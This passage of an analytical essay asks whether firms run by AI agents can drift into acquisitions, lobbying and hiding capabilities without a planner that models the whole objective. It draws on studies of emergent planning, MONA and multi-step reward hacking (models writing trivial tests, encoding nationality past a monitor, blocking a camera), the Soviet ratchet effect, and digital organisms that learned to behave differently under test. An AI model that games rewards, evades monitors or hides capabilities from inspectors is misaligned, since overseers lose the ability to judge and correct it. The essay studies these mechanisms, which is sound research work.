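Training can also teach a network to compare plans, at least in a puzzle. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so a careless move can make the puzzle impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a neural network that had learned the game over 250 million moves. The network was *model-free*, meaning that its designers had not given it a model of the game to plan with, but they had given it a structure that repeats its internal calculations several times before each move.

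Bush and colleagues counted the network as planning if it formed possible sequences of actions, evaluated them by their predicted consequences and let them influence its moves. They trained simple classifiers to predict, from the network's internal activity, which way the network would next push a box off each square. Together, the predictions traced routes from boxes to targets. The network extended these routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once, and it replaced some routes that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made it stand still for five moves at the start, its plans became more accurate.

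They then showed that the network's internal plans caused its moves by changing those plans. In levels designed with a short route and a long one, they altered the network's internal activity to represent the long route as planned and the short route as unused. When they altered the plan for the network's own path, it solved the level by the long route 90 to 99 per cent of the time, depending on the layer altered, compared with 28 to 34 per cent for random alterations of similar size. When they altered the plan for a box's path, the figures were 56 to 81 per cent, compared with 4 to 32 per cent for random alterations.

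This is good evidence that pressure to solve hard problems can produce a planner that nobody designed and that nobody would find by inspecting the program's code. The researchers saw similar signs in a simple version of Pac-Man and in another type of network playing Sokoban. They still call it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Sokoban is unusually favourable to planning because the player sees the whole board and every move has a predictable effect.

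The battery maker also divides its work among five agents, whereas in Sokoban one network controlled every move and learned from its success at the whole task. The closest equivalent would be to train all five agents together on the firm's profit. If the firm trained each agent on its own target, the same process could produce a planner for deliveries and another for uptime, but none for profit. So planning within a puzzle does not show that an organization will develop a planner for its own objective.

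## Whether strategies whose steps do not pay locally can be found

A firm with one planner for deliveries (procurement) and another for uptime (production) may pass up purchases that would raise its profit. Suppose the battery maker buys separator film, the thin plastic layer between a battery's electrodes, from a company whose film often jams the production line. The supplier won't improve the film under its current owner. Buying the supplier would cost procurement $10 million now and save production $4 million a year in stoppages for five years. Ignoring interest, the firm would gain $10 million (5 × 4 − 10). But the film is already cheap and arrives on time, so the purchase would affect procurement's score only by adding the $10 million cost. Procurement therefore declines, and production has no authority to buy the supplier itself.

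If the firm's accountants started charging the cost of stoppages to whichever agent bought the faulty material, the purchase would change the scores as follows, in millions of dollars over five years.

| Who is charged for stoppages | Procurement's score | Production's score | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | −10 | +20 | +10 |
| Procurement | +10 | 0 | +10 |

Under the new rule, procurement buys the supplier, even though no agent represents the firm's profit and the rule does not mention acquisitions. The charge doesn't have to be exact, since procurement will buy as long as it is charged more than half the cost of stoppages. But a charge that is far too high would cause bad purchases. If the accountants charged $8 million a year for stoppages that cost $4 million, procurement would pay up to $40 million for a supplier worth $20 million to the firm.

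The new rule would not help if scores reset every year, because the purchase loses $6 million in the first year and the running total becomes positive only in the third.

Procurement also has to foresee that owning the supplier would reduce stoppages. The example therefore supports the view that local planners are enough, provided the costs and benefits count toward the same score.

### Leaving by the nearest door

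Reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards, has a formal version of this problem. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) studies programs that learn a task by learning subtasks that a programmer has defined. A policy, or rule for choosing actions, is *hierarchically optimal* if it earns the highest total reward of any policy that fits the programmer's division of the task. It is *recursively optimal* if each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask, given the policies of any smaller subtasks within it. Recursive optimality is the weaker standard, but it lets a program learn a subtask without regard to its context and reuse it elsewhere.

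In Dietterich's example, a robot in one room has to reach a goal in the next room and loses a point for every move. The programmer defines one subtask for leaving the first room and another for reaching the goal. The first room has two doors, and if both count as equally good exits, the robot learns to leave by the nearer one. But the goal is two moves from the upper door and six from the lower. A robot three moves from the upper door and one from the lower would therefore take seven moves to reach the goal, when it could take five through the upper door. Each subtask's policy is the best one for that subtask, but the whole route is longer than necessary.

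The programmer can fix this by subtracting two points for leaving through the upper door and six for leaving through the lower one. The policy for leaving the room still doesn't depend on where the goal is, but its score now reflects how each exit affects what comes later. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) describes another fix, giving the subtask the relevant facts about its context, such as the destination.

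The programmer still has to find the right penalties. Dietterich describes a method by Dean and Lin that starts with guesses, solves the subtasks, and uses the results to improve the guesses. Dean and Lin proved that it eventually reaches a hierarchically optimal policy, so nobody needs to know the right penalties in advance. But the program has to solve the problem repeatedly, which may take as long as solving the undivided problem. For a firm, this would mean adjusting internal charges over many budget rounds.

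Badly defined subtasks can cause worse problems than a detour. Dietterich notes that if the robot can also move back west, and the second subtask counts leaving the second room as a success, the robot may go back and forth between the rooms forever. Two agents in a firm could likewise keep undoing each other's work while both score well.

### Three steps with a 1 per cent chance each

If the agents try things at random without planning, the time they take to find a strategy depends heavily on its number of steps. Suppose that buying the film supplier takes three steps: procurement agrees a price, finance releases the money, and compliance gets permission from the competition authority. In each round, each agent independently has a 1 per cent chance of trying its step, and no step is useful without the other two. The chance that all three happen in the same round is 0.01³, or one in a million,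 so the firm needs a million rounds on average.

The search is much shorter if the firm rewards each step and keeps it in place. Each step then takes 100 rounds to find on average, so all three take 300. At one round a day, that is about ten months instead of about 2,700 years. For k steps that each have a probability p, the search takes an average of 1/pᵏ rounds without these rewards and k/p with them. A fourth step would multiply the first average by 100 but add only 100 rounds to the second.

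A *stepping stone* is an intermediate step that earns a reward, so the firm keeps it until an agent finds the next one. Even one stepping stone makes the search much shorter. If only the first step earns a reward, finding it takes 100 rounds on average, and the other two steps take 10,000 to coincide. Routine moves can also be stepping stones. For example, finance's cash reserve could later pay for an acquisition. A firm that seems only to have taken sensible precautions may therefore have completed part of a strategy that no agent has in mind.

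Inertia partly substitutes for reward. If each agent has a 10 per cent chance per round of abandoning an unrewarded step, rather than abandoning it immediately, the three steps coincide after about 5,100 rounds on average. A firm that is slow to cancel useless projects would find the strategy about 200 times faster than one that cancels them at once, but it would also waste money on many other projects.

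### Digital organisms with and without stepping stones

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, tested how rewarding intermediate steps affects the evolution of computer programs that copy themselves. Random copying errors make some programs different from their parents. The programs compete for processing time, and they get more of it if they perform logic functions on strings of 32 binary digits. The hardest function, EQU, compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match. The programs have only one logical instruction, and must use it at least five times, in the right arrangement, to perform EQU. Every population started from an ancestor that could copy itself but perform none of the functions.

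When Lenski and colleagues rewarded EQU and eight simpler functions, with larger rewards for harder functions, EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. When they rewarded only EQU, it evolved in none of 50. The EQU-only populations did not fail for lack of attempts, since they tested more distinct programs on average, about 21.5 million compared with 12.2 million. The experiment shows that rewarding simpler functions makes EQU much more likely to evolve. It does not prove that EQU cannot evolve without those rewards, because no successes in 50 is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6 per cent.

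No single simpler function had to be rewarded for EQU to evolve. The researchers also tried 36 sets of rewards that each left out one or two of the simpler functions. EQU evolved at least once under every set, and in 124 of 360 populations overall. If firms are similar, an auditor who blocked one route to a strategy might achieve little while others stayed open.

Some of the steps were harmful at first. In one population, a mutation destroyed the ability to perform a simple function, and only two organisms ever had that version of the program. The next mutation in that line produced EQU, which disappeared when the researchers reversed the harmful mutation. They found the same dependence on a harmful mutation in 3 of the 23 successful populations. Selection can therefore build on a step that lowers the score, as long as the step survives until the next one occurs.

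Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing a function that organisms could build from simpler, useful ones, and replied that evolutionary theory requires this. That is a fair reply for biology, but nobody has arranged a firm's targets so that they lead towards acquisitions or lobbying. EQU also had the largest reward, and a single organism received the rewards for all its functions. In the battery maker, each agent is rewarded separately. The agents could complete all three steps of the film purchase for local reasons, and the firm might still later sell the supplier if no score included the benefit of owning it.

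A similar experiment with a language model suggests that the choice of stepping stones matters too. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, trained a small model to find a path through a star-shaped network with ten branches of ten points each. This training makes rewarded answers more likely, but the model never found a correct path, so there was nothing to reward. Three methods intended for such cases also failed. Two of them score each step of the model's reasoning by how much it raises the chance of a correct answer. They estimate that chance by having a model finish the answer several times, so if no attempt succeeds, every step scores zero.

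The model did learn the task when Prakash and Buvanesh mixed in networks with five branches of five points. Even easier networks did not help. With two branches, the model often learned to check only two before answering, and with branches of two points, it learned to look up the answer without searching. An easier task therefore helps only if it rewards something that the harder task also requires. The researchers did not need to know in advance which networks would help, because a mixture of all of them also worked. They tested one small model on one kind of puzzle and leave open whether the result holds for mathematics or programming. A firm that gives its agents many tasks of varying difficulty might include the right easier tasks by accident.

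### Training an agent on one step at a time

Some safety researchers prevent agents from learning strategies whose early steps lead to reward only later. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) wanted to stop *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. They call reward hacking multi-step if it needs at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. Buying the film supplier has the same structure, although the firm's owners would welcome it.

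Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose actions for both their immediate and later rewards. MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) trains it only on the reward for the current action. That reward includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without observing what it leads to. The agent can still learn a long plan, but only if the overseer approves of each step.

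The researchers compared the two methods in three environments. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming task, then wrote code, and earned a reward if the code passed those tests. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests and then poor code that passed them. Under MONA, the model's measured reward was lower, but its code did better on a separate set of good tests.

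In the second environment, a language model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then make a decision from the rewrite. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision. Under ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of the rewrite, for example by describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that penalized mentions of nationality did not catch this. The MONA model did about as well as it could without using nationality, so its measured accuracy was lower.

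The third environment was a small grid in which an agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the game when it records a box going in, so an agent that first blocks the camera can score twice. The agent learned to block the camera under ordinary training but not under MONA. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from the original team's published data, that agents trained with one common algorithm hacked the reward 91.5 per cent of the time under ordinary training and never under MONA.

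The most relevant result for a divided firm is that the models in Farquhar and colleagues' programming task tried multi-step hacks under both methods. Under MONA, the models did not learn to repeat these hacks because the later reward did not reinforce the earlier step. The agents could still find the strategy, but local scoring kept them from retaining it. A firm that rewards each agent only for its own step could similarly find a good strategy many times and drop it every time.

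The strategy came back when later results could affect the score for an earlier step. In one version of the loan task, the overseer based its approval of the summary on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading it. The model again learned to signal nationality, this time to the copy. Charging stoppages to procurement links procurement's score to later results in the same way, so an auditor who wanted to prevent multi-step strategies would have to examine the firm's internal charges as well as its agents.

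MONA also limits performance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players first took it for a mistake and later considered it brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved of it, so an agent trained with MONA would have been unlikely to learn it. Good overseers are also hard to build. Heath replaced the original overseer, which had perfect foresight, with one that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour. The best agent trained this way never hacked the reward, but it did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent for the original MONA agent. Heath attributes this to insufficient training, since these trial runs had at most 3,072 training steps, while the original experiments had about a million.

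These results support part of the claim about planners. When the score for each step excludes later results, the agent learns a useful long plan only if an overseer can see where it leads, and the overseer is then acting as the planner. But MONA cannot prevent a one-step hack, such as writing code that contains the expected answers. Similarly, if one agent in a firm had the authority to complete the film purchase in a single action, it would not matter whether the separate steps were rewarded.

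### What shortens the search

A million rounds of random search for the film purchase would take a firm a long time, but a computer simulating 1,000 rounds a second would finish them in about 17 minutes. The simulation would have to include the purchase's effect on production, however. If it counted only procurement's costs, the search would reject the purchase no matter how many rounds it ran.

Simulations also contain errors, and a long search will find them. Suppose one combination in a million is profitable, but the simulation wrongly shows a profit for one in 10,000. A million rounds would produce about 100 false successes for every real one, and the firm would need some other way to tell them apart. Farquhar and colleagues point out that an agent trained in a simulator has no incentive to use features of the real world that the simulator leaves out. For example, an agent could not learn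 to lobby in a simulation without regulators.

Even a crude model can help a search start in a good place. Organization researchers often describe strategy as a landscape, where each location is a combination of choices and its height is the firm's performance. Marengo, Settepanella and Valente (2023) explain that in a rugged landscape, local adaptation and selection lead to the nearest peak, which may be far from the best one. Gavetti and Levinthal (2000), in *Looking forward and looking backward*, simulated firms whose managers had a simplified model of such a landscape. The model left out many of the choices but was still a powerful guide for their initial search. This suggests that some foresight helps, though it may not require an accurate model of the whole firm.

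A language model can shorten the search in another way, by proposing several coordinated steps at once. *Evolution through Large Models* (2022) measured how often a single change could fix every bug in a short program. The program had up to five bugs: four wrong variable names and a wrong number in a calculation. With all five present, random changes never worked in 100,000 attempts, while a language model trained to edit code was able to fix them all in one edit.

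The effect on the film purchase could be very large. Suppose an agent still thinks of the first step in 1 per cent of rounds, but when it does, it has a 50 per cent chance of including each of the other two. The probability of including all three is then 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25 per cent, and the average wait falls from 1,000,000 rounds to 400, even without stepping stones. The agent needs to know how acquisitions work, but it does not need to aim for the firm's profit. Finance would still have to agree to release the money.

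Recent systems suggest that such savings are possible when trials take little time or compute. *The Little Scientist* (2026) reports that a language model that formed and tested hypotheses one after another achieved a top-ranked result with 2,100 model calls. FunSearch, an earlier system that evolves programs, used 2,000,000 programs for a single mathematical problem. The comparison is rough because the two systems searched under different conditions.

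Language models also appear to search less widely than their speed suggests. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) asked models to change a small program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid change. They measured variety by comparing the programs' structures, ignoring details such as whether a robot turned left or right. In 87 per cent of the runs, more than 93 per cent of the changes led back to a structure that had already appeared. A traditional method that made random changes did not converge in this way. The researchers deliberately left out selection, and many practical systems have ways to preserve variety. Still, the result suggests that language models may speed up the search for familiar combinations, such as buying a supplier, much more than the search for unusual ones.

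### Strategies that allow only one attempt

Selection can't improve a strategy if the first failure ends the search. For example, only one film supplier may be for sale, and a failed purchase could leave a firm without the money to try another.

*Cautious Exploitation* separates discovery problems, where it is hard to find a good action among many, from evaluation problems, where it is hard to judge an option that somebody has already found. Language models can recall many known strategies, so most of the difficulty with a one-time strategy is in evaluating it.

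Even a successful attempt provides little information. Suppose the film purchase still costs $10 million but now saves $20 million if it works and nothing if it doesn't. The purchase is worth making if the chance of success is above 50 per cent, but the firm can't tell from one success or failure whether that chance is 40 or 60 per cent. It would need to observe roughly 65 similar purchases to distinguish the two with an error rate of about 5 per cent.

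The battery maker could look at purchases by other firms, if the records include the failures. It could also make its own attempt easier to reverse by first buying a small share in the supplier or renting one of its production lines. This would split one large step into several smaller ones, each with its own result. But some effects appear only after the full purchase, such as a rival refusing to keep selling to the battery maker.

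The firm can also test its forecasting methods instead of the strategy. Procurement may buy a company once in ten years, but it could make hundreds of predictions a year about prices, delays and faulty materials. The firm could keep the methods that predict best and use them to judge the purchase. Selection would then happen before the single attempt and would produce something much like a planner. This depends on skill at everyday predictions carrying over to a rare decision, which the firm could not check beforehand.

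A forecast for a one-time strategy does not have to cover the whole objective. If stoppages were charged to its score, procurement could compare the price of the supplier with the charges it expected to avoid. It would leave out any harm that no agent's score included, such as lost sales if customers who also compete with the supplier moved their orders elsewhere. To account for such harm before its only attempt, the firm would need a component that considered the effect on the whole business.

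## Acquiring suppliers, lobbying regulators and hiding capabilities, case by case

If a strategy requires a planner that considers the whole business, no unit should be able to reach it just by doing its own job well. Those who think new power-seeking strategies need such a planner expect this of acquiring suppliers, lobbying regulators and hiding capabilities. One way to check is to start from an agent's ordinary duties at the battery maker, trace the shortest route to each strategy, and look for a step where some agent has to think beyond its own work. Researchers have studied how companies and Soviet factories took similar routes, and one computer experiment produced a form of concealment that nobody planned.

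### From a buffer stock to a purchase

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik explained in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978) why companies try to control the firms they buy from. Their *resource dependence theory* starts from the fact that every organization needs resources, many of which other organizations hold. If the battery maker can't do without a certain graphite company, that company has power over it equal to the battery maker's dependence. The dependence is mutual if the graphite company sells most of its output to the battery maker.

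Suppose the battery maker buys all its graphite from one company, and procurement has to keep the graphite arriving on time at a low price. Procurement might take the following steps, each because the one before it failed.

| Step | Problem it addresses | How it can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Stock for 30 days | Short delays | A flood closes the supplier for 60 days |
| Second supplier | Trouble at one company | Both suppliers buy from the same mine |
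| Ten-year contract | Competition for scarce graphite | The supplier earns more by breaking the contract |
| 20 per cent stake and a board seat | Too little warning and influence | The other shareholders outvote the battery maker |
| Purchase of the supplier | No control over who gets graphite first | The supplier's own mine runs short |

A contract may not be enough to secure the graphite. Suppose it fixes the price at $8,000 a tonne, with a penalty of $2,000 for each tonne the supplier fails to deliver. If another buyer offers $11,000 during a shortage, the supplier can break the contract, pay the penalty and keep $9,000, which is $1,000 more than the battery maker would pay. Procurement could ask for a larger penalty, but the supplier would charge more for agreeing to it, and a bankrupt supplier would not pay it. The battery maker would avoid this problem if it owned the supplier, because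 it could then decide who gets the graphite.

Procurement can follow this route without a model of the whole business, because it only has to work out why deliveries failed last time and what would have prevented that. Holding stock, adding a second supplier and signing a contract would probably fit within its normal budget. Buying a stake in a supplier is the first step that requires someone to look beyond procurement, because it uses cash that finance is protecting and that the firm could spend on something else.

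The owners could deal with this by charging each agent interest on the money it ties up. At 10 per cent, a $10 million stake would cost procurement $1 million a year, and buying the whole supplier for $50 million would cost $5 million a year, ignoring the supplier's own profits. Procurement could compare these charges with the cost of late deliveries. Someone has to choose the interest rate, but procurement can then use it much as Hayek's manufacturers use the price of tin.

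Procurement may also get money more easily when graphite is scarce. Pfeffer and Salancik argued that departments that handle an organization's most critical dependencies tend to gain influence inside it. A run of missed deliveries could therefore lead the owners to give procurement a budget large enough to buy a supplier.

As with the film supplier, procurement would ignore any harm that its score left out, such as the graphite company's environmental liabilities. A local planner can therefore find the purchase, but it won't reliably reject one that is bad for the firm.

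In 1919, General Motors signed a ten-year contract with Fisher Body, which made car bodies, and bought 60 per cent of the company. It bought the rest in 1926. General Motors' top executives arranged these deals, not a purchasing department acting on its own. But economists disagree about the executives' reasons, and a purchasing department could have had some of the proposed reasons too.

Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian argued in 1978 that demand for closed car bodies had grown much faster than General Motors and Fisher Body expected, so General Motors was paying too much under their contract. They also said that Fisher had refused to build its plants next to General Motors' assembly plants. On this account, a manager who cared only about the price and delivery of car bodies would have had good reason to recommend buying Fisher. Ronald Coase reviewed the evidence in 2000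 and rejected this account. He thought General Motors had mainly wanted to bring the Fisher brothers further into its management. That reason would matter to someone thinking about the whole company, because a purchasing department's results do not include the quality of the top executives.

Delta Air Lines gave a narrower justification when it bought an oil refinery in Pennsylvania for $150 million in 2012. It expected to save about $300 million a year on jet fuel, its largest expense. A fuel department could have made that argument without considering routes, fares or aircraft. The purchase shows that a company can justify buying a refinery almost entirely by one unit's costs. It does not establish who first had the idea, and a fuel department could not have approved the deal alone.

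The case for a whole-objective planner is stronger when the purpose of a purchase is to hurt a rival. None of the battery maker's five agents has a target for market share or for rivals' access to graphite. Procurement would have no reason to buy a graphite company that supplied only a competitor and could not improve the battery maker's deliveries. But it might buy another graphite company to secure its own deliveries and then fill the battery maker's orders first, which could leave competitors short anyway. The firm would then gain power over its rivals even though no agent had considered them.

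A local planner is therefore enough for acquisitions that secure supplies, as long as it has access to the money. Trial and error alone could plausibly produce the long contract, since the steps leading to it are cheap and each has a visible effect on delivery times. It is a poor explanation for buying the supplier, which is too expensive to try at random.

### When a compliance office starts to lobby

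The compliance agent's target is to file reports on time and in order, so its most direct reason to influence regulators is to limit its paperwork. Suppose regulators propose monthly reports on solvents instead of quarterly ones. If one filing in 50 contains an error, the agent can expect an error about every four years with monthly reports and about every twelve with quarterly ones. It therefore submits a comment asking regulators to keep quarterly reports. If the comment arrives too late to make a difference, the agent may learn to contact regulators before they draft the next rule. It may later ask them to simplify an existing rule.

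This is already lobbying, and every step improves compliance's own score. Moving from lobbying about paperwork to lobbying about what the rules allow is harder, because looser rules don't raise that score. Production would have to ask compliance for help, or the owners would have to give some agent a target that includes changing the rules, as companies do when they open a government affairs office.

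Drutman (2012), in *The Business Of America is Lobbying*, studied what happens once such offices exist. He interviewed 60 lobbyists for companies and trade associations, and collected lobbying records from 1981 to 2005 for the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. In that time, the number of lobbyists working for these companies rose from 1,475 to 2,765. Drutman asked whether political events explained the growth or whether companies had learned to lobby.

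He drew on several theories of the firm, two of which resemble positions in the dispute about planners. In the neoclassical theory, a company is a single, fully informed actor. It lobbies when it can gain more from a policy than the lobbying costs, and stops once politicians have settled the issue. In the agent-based theory, a company is a web of individuals who pursue their own interests. Its lobbyists want managers to believe that lobbying matters, because the lobbyists then get more money and freedom.

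If companies behaved like the single actor, their lobbying should rise and fall with political attention to their industry. Drutman compared the numbers of lobbyists and congressional hearings for four industries and found the following correlations, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Industry | 1981–1995 | 1997–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmaceuticals | 0.60 | −0.37 |
| High technology | 0.24 | −0.52 |
| Financial services | 0.52 | −0.45 |
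| Telecommunications | 0.07 | 0.90 |

In three of the four industries, companies kept adding lobbyists in the later period while hearings became less frequent. The later figures cover only eight years for each industry, and hearings are a rough measure of what a company might gain or lose. But Drutman also found that, in a typical year, about 97 per cent of companies with at least one lobbyist of their own in Washington still had one the next year.

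The interviews give a better idea of where the strategies came from. About half of the lobbyists who worked directly for a company said they had to persuade sceptical managers that their work was valuable. One described half of the job as "internal lobbying". Another recalled a boss saying, "You've taught us to do things we didn't know could ever be done." Among companies with similar sales, average spending on lobbying was $1.5 million a year where managers were sceptical and $3.6 million where they were convinced. Lobbyists have an interest in describing themselves as useful, so their accounts need some caution, but so many of them had no obvious reason to invent sceptical managers.

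If these accounts are right, executives often did not see the opportunities until a specialist pointed them out. Drutman (2015), in a later book with the same title, argues that lobbyists drive the growth because managers depend on them for political information and advice. He adds that companies may lobby against each other for years without either side winning, while only their lobbyists benefit. A planner that modeled the whole objective might have closed some of these lobbying offices. A unit with a political mandate can therefore make a company more politically active than its profits would justify.

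Few companies start lobbying, but those that do usually continue. *The Dynamics of Firm Lobbying* (Kerr, Lincoln and Mishra, 2013) followed 3,260 listed American companies from 1998 to 2006 and found that only 10 per cent lobbied at any point in that period. A company that lobbied one year had a 92 per cent chance of lobbying the next. In a typical year, 96 per cent of lobbying spending came from companies that had also lobbied the year before.

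LSE's *The largest firms do the most lobbying and rarely stop* (2015) says lobbying is hard to begin because a company has to set up an operation, make contacts, gain the trust of policy makers and learn how the process works. Suppose this costs $400,000, and a new issue would bring in $300,000 after the cost of the campaign. A company that already has lobbyists would gain $300,000 by taking up the issue, while one without them would lose $100,000, so it would start only if it expected later issues to make up the loss. The same costs make companies reluctant to stop. If an office loses $100,000 in a quiet year, keeping it open through three quiet years costs less than closing it and paying $400,000 to start again.

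Kerr, Lincoln and Mishra used a change in immigration law to test this explanation. The limit on H-1B visas, which American employers use to hire skilled workers from abroad, fell sharply in 2004 because an earlier law expired. That law had set its expiry date before the period they studied, so lobbying during those years could not have caused the drop. Companies that already lobbied on other subjects responded by lobbying on immigration. The lower limit did not lead other companies to start lobbying, even those that depended heavily on the visas.

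This result fits the view that an existing unit matters more than a company's interest in an issue, but it does not rule out a planner that models the whole objective. The paper's model treats each company as a single decision-maker that accounts for start-up costs, which would also keep lobbying for years. High persistence is therefore equally good evidence for a careful planner and for an office that keeps finding work for itself.

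Two other findings help to separate these explanations, but they point in different directions. The scepticism of the managers Drutman describes suggests that lobbyists saw value the leadership had missed. In an earlier version of their paper, Kerr and colleagues found that, among companies already lobbying, a company's response to the visa limit depended on how important the issue was to its business, not on how much it had lobbied before. Lobbyists who only wanted more work would have had less reason to be selective. The evidence seems to fit a specialist office that looks for issues affecting the business, under managers with limited knowledge of what it could achieve.

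Someone still has to create such an office. In the mid-1970s, hundreds of American companies hired their first lobbyists after Congress passed a series of environmental and consumer safety laws. Their managers were reacting to a threat to the whole business, which partly supports the claim about planners. However, reacting to a threat requires much less than comparing strategies by their effect on long-run profit. Drutman also describes a behavioural theory in which companies follow routines until a crisis makes them look for an alternative, which then becomes a new routine.

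Companies may not usually start lobbying through compliance work, either. Drutman asked 31 company lobbyists to rate their reasons for having a Washington office from 1 to 7. Protection against harmful policy changes averaged 6.2, seeking favourable changes 5.7, and compliance, licensing and similar dealings with regulators 4.4. The lobbyists were rating reasons for keeping an office, so their answers are weak evidence of how it began, but they don't particularly support the idea that lobbying grows out of filing reports.

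Lobbying about paperwork requires only a compliance agent that plans for its own target. The same kind of agent can handle broader lobbying once it has a budget and a mandate to change rules. Creating that mandate in the first place is the step most likely to require a planner that models the whole objective, especially if the benefits are spread over several units, as with a safety-rule campaign that no unit would fund alone. Even then, the owners could give an agent the mandate without having a particular campaign in mind.

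### Hiding capacity from the people who set targets

Soviet factory managers often had good reason to hide what their factories could do. *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957), by the economist Joseph Berliner, describes this based on interviews with people who had left the country. Central planners gave each factory a production target, and the manager's bonus and career depended on meeting it. Managers responded by hoarding machinery, workers and materials in case supplies ran short.

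If a factory produced more than the plan required, the planners usually raised its target for the following year. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*, after the toothed wheel that turns in only one direction. A manager therefore had to weigh the bonus for producing more now against the higher target that would probably follow.

An example with invented numbers shows how a manager can earn more by hiding capacity. A factory can make 120 tractors this year, and its target is 100. Next year it can make 120 if supplies arrive or 108 if they don't, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The manager earns 10,000 roubles for meeting the target and 100 roubles for each tractor above it. This year's output becomes next year's target.

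| This year's output | This year's bonus | Next year's bonus with good supplies | Next year's bonus with poor supplies | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 12,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 17,000 |
| 108 | 10,800 | 11,200 | 10,000 | 21,400 |

The manager makes only 108 tractors and hides the capacity to make 12 more, giving up 1,200 roubles this year and expecting to earn 5,600 more next year. The country loses 12 tractors this year. The manager needs to know about the factory, its supplies and the planners' rule, but needs no view on how many tractors the country should have.

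Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, extended the problem to many periods and added uncertainty. A simplified version shows how strong the incentive can be. Suppose the bonus is b for each unit above the target, and the planners raise or lower the next target by a fraction λ of the difference between output and the current target. One extra unit this year then raises next year's target by λ, the target after that by λ(1 − λ), and so on. If the manager values next year's income at δ times this year's, the extra unit is worth

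b × (1 − δ) / (1 − δ + δλ).

With δ at 0.9 and λ at 0.5, this is about 18 per cent of b. A bonus of 100 roubles therefore motivates the manager about as much as 18 roubles would if the targets never changed. If δ is 0, extra output is worth the full bonus, so a manager who cares only about this year has no reason to hide capacity. This kind of concealment depends on the unit giving weight to its later scores.

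It also depends on the planners knowing less than the manager. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) starts from this assumption, because a firm generally knows more about what it can produce than a central planner does. The planner could try to infer what the firm can produce from its past output, but this makes high output dangerous for the firm.

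The same incentive discouraged new technology. According to Tony Cliff, a Marxist critic of the Soviet system, planners added the expected savings from a technical improvement to the factory's target, and the manager was penalized if the savings did not appear. Cliff quotes a Moscow party official who complained that many managers were "clinging firmly to obsolete equipment". Managers also exaggerated their output when it fell below the plan, so whether they reported too much or too little depended on their scores.

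In *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*, Bhaskar notes that the ratchet effect also occurs in capitalist firms, for example when a company installs new equipment and has to learn how much work to expect from it. But an organization with rising targets doesn't necessarily have this problem. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) found substantial ratchet effects only when the labour market had no competition. Competition nearly eliminated them, whether market conditions favoured firms or workers.

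*The Ratchet Effect* (Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer, 2022) provides further counter-evidence from nine annual surveys of companies between 2011 and 2019. The researchers found strong evidence that companies raise targets after good performance. But good performance was associated with targets that seemed easier in the next period, so they rejected the ratchet-effect hypothesis. The pattern was more pronounced where companies could make more credible long-term commitments. A company may therefore be able to raise targets without encouraging managers to hide what they can achieve, if they trust it not to take away all the benefit of doing well.

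The Soviet case shows that hiding capabilities can be a local strategy. Managers planned for their own bonuses, and their concealment worked against the larger organization's goals. The claim about planners, however, mainly concerns an organization that hides its capabilities from outsiders to gain power. The battery maker's production agent could have a similar local reason to hide capabilities from outsiders. If regulators stopped any line whose agents could redesign a battery without human engineers, the production agent would keep such work away from inspectors just to keep its line running, and the firm would avoid oversight as a result.

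### Programs that stopped copying themselves under test

The production agent in that example understands what inspectors would do, but a computer experiment by Charles Ofria suggests that concealment can also arise without that understanding. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) describe it in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of stories from researchers who work with evolving programs. Ofria was studying how self-copying programs, like those that evolved the logic function EQU, cope with frequent mutations.

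Here too, programs that performed certain tasks copied themselves faster. Ofria wanted to remove this advantage so that he could measure how well the programs resisted the harmful effects of mutations. Whenever a program mutated, the system paused and tested the new version in a separate environment. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Ofria expected copying rates to stay constant, and at first they did, but then they began to rise.

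This happened because the test always used the same inputs. The programs had evolved to recognize those inputs and stop copying themselves, so mutants passed the test and then copied themselves quickly afterwards. Ofria then gave the test the same random mixture of inputs that the programs received in their normal environment. This helped, but copying rates still rose. The programs now performed the useful tasks only some of the time, so they sometimes passed the test by chance and benefited from the tasks later.

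Suppose a program performs a task with probability p each time it has the opportunity, and that performing the task during a test reveals the capability. The chance that the program hides the capability in one test and then uses it at the next opportunity is p(1 − p). This is highest at p = 1/2, where it is 25 per cent, and falls to 9 per cent at p = 0.9. Random behaviour can therefore help a program hide a capability and use it later, even when nothing distinguishes a test from normal use.

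Ofria eventually solved the problem by monitoring copying rates along each line of descent and immediately eliminating any program that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors had. He was now measuring what the programs did in their normal environment, so good behaviour during a separate test no longer helped them.

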